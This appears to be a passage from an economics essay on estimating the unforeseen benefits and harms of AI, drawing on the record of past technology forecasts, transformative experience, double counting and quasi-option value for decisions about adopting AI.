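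Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the panel had eight experts from industry and universities. They rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and Albright averaged their ratings. About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate. The best forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

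Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the expectations on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, although they also denied in their book that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He adds that the score is hard to judge because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were.

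So the economist's $1 trillion may not even be a lower bound. If all her named goods are equally valuable and only 45 percent of them arrive, they will be worth $450 billion, and unforeseen goods would have to supply the other $550 billion for the total to reach $1 trillion. She can avoid this problem by multiplying each good's value by the chance it arrives, but Kahn and Wiener's record suggests she would set those chances too high.

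The score does not measure how much of the value of new goods in 2000 came from goods on the list. To measure that, someone would have to start with the goods people valued most in 2000 and check which ones Kahn and Wiener had named. This would be difficult because their predictions were broadly worded. For example, they predicted cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication, perhaps using satellites, lasers and "light pipes". A generous judge might credit them with predicting the internet and everything on it, but a strict one would object that they named neither email nor Wikipedia.

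Judges disagree even about which forecasts came true. Albright's panelists differed greatly in how many they counted as correct, and Rantanen (2007) judged that only about 20 of the 100 had happened by 2000.

Forecasting a technology is also easier than forecasting its effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies. An economist who correctly predicts a new good may therefore still badly misjudge its value.

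### Choosing which past to learn from

To use this record, the economist needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI to learn from. The choice matters because Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 percent. The goods the economist has named might be worth $800 billion if AI's goods are mostly software, but $500 billion or less would be more realistic if they are mostly medical treatments.

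Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, thought that electronics had misled people about the pace of change in general. Someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Some of the missing goods, such as automated grocery stores, were technically feasible, but Kay says people did not want them.

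Survivorship bias also distorts the record, because people remember the unforeseen goods that succeeded, such as antibiotics, and forget the predicted goods that never came and the surprising ones that nobody bought. A multiplier based only on famous successes will be too high. The same bias can affect which technologies are chosen as precedents. Lasers and nuclear explosives for mining were on the same list in 1967, and an economist who uses only lasers as a precedent for AI has assumed that AI will succeed.

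If a new technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it. Because of this survivorship bias, the fact that new goods have mostly improved lives so far is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

Keynes's 1930 essay is a different kind of precedent because he forecast the total rise in living standards but named almost none of the goods behind it. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century. In Angus Maddison's historical estimates, British GDP per person was already about 3.7 times its 1930 level by 2001, so Keynes's lower figure looks quite accurate. He asked readers to think of the growth in capital as "houses, transport, and the like", and did not mention televisions, computers or antibiotics.

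Keynes's forecast of how people would live was much less accurate. He thought people's absolute needs, those they feel regardless of what others have, might soon be met, and that a fifteen-hour working week would then be enough. Most full-time employees work more than twice that. New goods may be part of the reason, since they give people more to work for. But he also said the desire to be better off than others might never be satisfied, which could explain long hours even without new goods.

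### Harms that nobody can name either

So far the economist has ignored harm. If AI can bring unforeseen benefits, it can also bring unforeseen harms, so a lower bound on its benefits is not a lower bound on its benefits minus its harms.

If unknown harms have the same lognormal distribution as unforeseen benefits, and the two are independent, they cancel out on average and the expected total returns to $1 trillion. But the outcomes would be much more spread out than before, with a nearly 1 in 3 chance that AI does more harm than good.

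Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology can also do more damage. If that is true of AI, and unforeseen benefits also grow with capability, an economist has to assume the same level of capability when estimating both benefits and harms.

There are reasons to expect unknown benefits to be larger than unknown harms. Sellers have an incentive to spread goods that people like, while people can refuse products they expect to harm them, and governments can ban products once the damage becomes clear. These protections fail when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, when users feel trapped, as many students do with TikTok, or when the harm is permanent. The case for ignoring unknown harms is therefore reasonable for a new kitchen appliance but weak for a technology that might cause human extinction.

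### Goods that change what people want

A new good can also change the people who judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her main example is becoming a parent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Some new experiences teach people something without changing what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. You cannot learn from a description what it tastes like or how much you will like it.

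Suppose AI leads to an implant that gives people a new sense. A woman might pay nothing for it today, but after living with it for a year she might refuse $100,000 to have it removed. An economist can use any of the four treatments to get a total in dollars, but must still decide whether to measure the implant's worth by the woman's present values or her later ones.

*Value of risk in transformative experience* describes two proposals by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. If the woman does not know how much she would enjoy the new sense the implant would give her, she can assign probabilities to different amounts of enjoyment. If her values would change, she can take a weighted average of her present and future values. With equal weights, the implant is worth at least $50,000 to her. But she has to choose the weights, and other weights could give any value from zero upward.

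People can guess what many new goods will be like by comparing them with familiar ones. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites work by Zimmerman and Ullman on this kind of comparison. For example, someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. Someone who had used a search engine could have guessed roughly what a chatbot would be like. Such comparisons fail for a completely new sense, and perhaps also for the goods that would raise Trammell's welfare ceiling the most.

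Other people's reports can help too, but only if they come from people in a similar position. The encyclopedia gives an example based on work by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. Someone who plans to decline pain relief shouldn't rely on the first figure. Similarly, most people today seem glad to have antibiotics and cars, but that helps predict how people will feel about AI's goods only if those goods are similar in the relevant respects.

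Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, argue that such choices are best seen as ones in which people expect their awareness to grow. This describes the economist's position well, since she expects AI to reveal possibilities that are missing from her list but cannot add them yet.

Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that transformative experiences limit people's ability to plan collectively as well as individually. Keynes expected abundance to change a society's values, so that people who no longer needed to accumulate wealth would see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. A future he considered good might have looked lazy to many people in 1930.

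### What belongs in the sum

An economist who adds a separate amount for unforeseen goods can easily count some of their value twice. Suppose her $1 trillion came from a GDP forecast that extends past growth, as Keynes's forecast did, instead of from a list of goods. Past growth already includes part of the gain from goods that no earlier forecaster named, so her $1 trillion already includes some of the value she is adding.

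Most of the benefit that past growth leaves out is the gain when a good first appears. For a product like the one that first sold for $20, the economist should therefore add only the $45 gain at entry to her GDP forecast, not the full $80. An estimate based on the value of a statistical life needs no addition, since it already covers everything people expect to enjoy.

New goods also compete with one another. If her list includes an effective treatment for dementia and AI then produces an unforeseen drug that prevents dementia, the treatment loses most of its value, and the drug adds only its advantage over the treatment.

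Many of the goods AI makes possible will depend on other things, as cars depend on fuel and roads, so it is hard to say how much of their value is due to AI. A drug designed by AI would still need clinical trials, factories and doctors. Patients might get nothing if the AI or any one of these three were missing, but crediting each of the four with the drug's full value would count that value four times.

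An estimate should credit AI only with goods that would otherwise arrive later or never. Suppose an unforeseen good is worth $50 billion a year. Without discounting, AI adds $500 billion if it brings the good ten years early, and $2.5 trillion over fifty years if nobody would have invented it without AI. A multiplier based on history does not distinguish these cases, because it covers new goods from every source. A growth rate of the product range inferred from interest rates has the same problem, because it includes goods that people would have invented anyway.

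### The value of finding out first

If nobody can estimate unforeseen benefits well now, it may be worth learning more before making an irreversible choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately. Arrow and Fisher called the value of such learning quasi-option value. It has the same source as the value of keeping a financial option open.

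The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the concept with a forest that farmers could clear. With made-up numbers, farmland would yield $100 million in each of two periods, or $200 million in total. The forest would yield $20 million in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth $300 million, if someone finds a valuable species in it, or $40 million, if no one does. If people had to decide once and for all, they would clear the forest, because preserving it would be worth 20 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 40 = $190 million on average.

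But they can also wait one period and see what the forest contains. If it is valuable they keep it, and if not they clear it then and earn the second $100 million. Waiting is worth

20 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 100 = $220 million

which is $20 million more than the better of the two immediate choices. That $20 million is the quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

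The argument holds only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If people would learn nothing more about the forest by waiting, they should clear it at once. Quasi-option value only shows that a decision can be better with a chance to learn first than without one, so the economist can't add it to her $1 trillion as an extra benefit.

In the forest example, unforeseen benefits favor waiting because clearing the forest would destroy them. With AI, they could favor either waiting or proceeding. Quasi-option value counts against launching a system that nobody can switch off, which would end the chance to learn about its dangers, and also against a permanent ban, which would end the chance to learn what goods AI might have brought. A temporary pause keeps both options open for society, but not for people who die during it. The OECD describes a similar problem with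 climate change, where money spent on prevention may be unrecoverable and damage from waiting may be irreversible.

Whether to wait also depends on how people learn about AI's dangers. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption assumes that society learns about dangers simply as time passes. If some dangers appear only when people use AI, people can't learn about them by waiting.

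Take an AI product that brings $1 billion of benefits a year but, if it turns out to be harmful, also does $4 billion of damage a year. Without any chance to learn, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose that a year of use reveals any harm, and that people can then stop. Over two years, and ignoring discounting, the product is worth trying if the chance of harm is below 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, the first year loses $0.6 billion on average, and the second gains $0.6 billion because people continue only if the product is safe. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's 2024 draft would give 67 percent.)

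If people can't stop using the product, an optimist should start more slowly than she would if there were nothing to learn. A pessimist who would otherwise avoid the product may want to try it on a small scale. Gans considers only unknown harms, but the argument applies to unknown benefits too, since people discover many uses of a new tool by using it.

Small trials can therefore be better than either waiting or full adoption. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, treat precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises they have not thought of. *Climate Change*, a paper from the University of Queensland, explains that Grant and Quiggin would not reject every plan with unknown dangers. A pilot project may reveal the hazards without risking the large losses that the full project could cause.

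There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, respondents needed compensation worth over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup. But a study of Costa Rican forests found that the value of waiting mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

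Even a safe trial may be too small or too short to show what happens when everyone uses a product. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which could at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A regulator who saw only the first effect might keep a good product out of schools.
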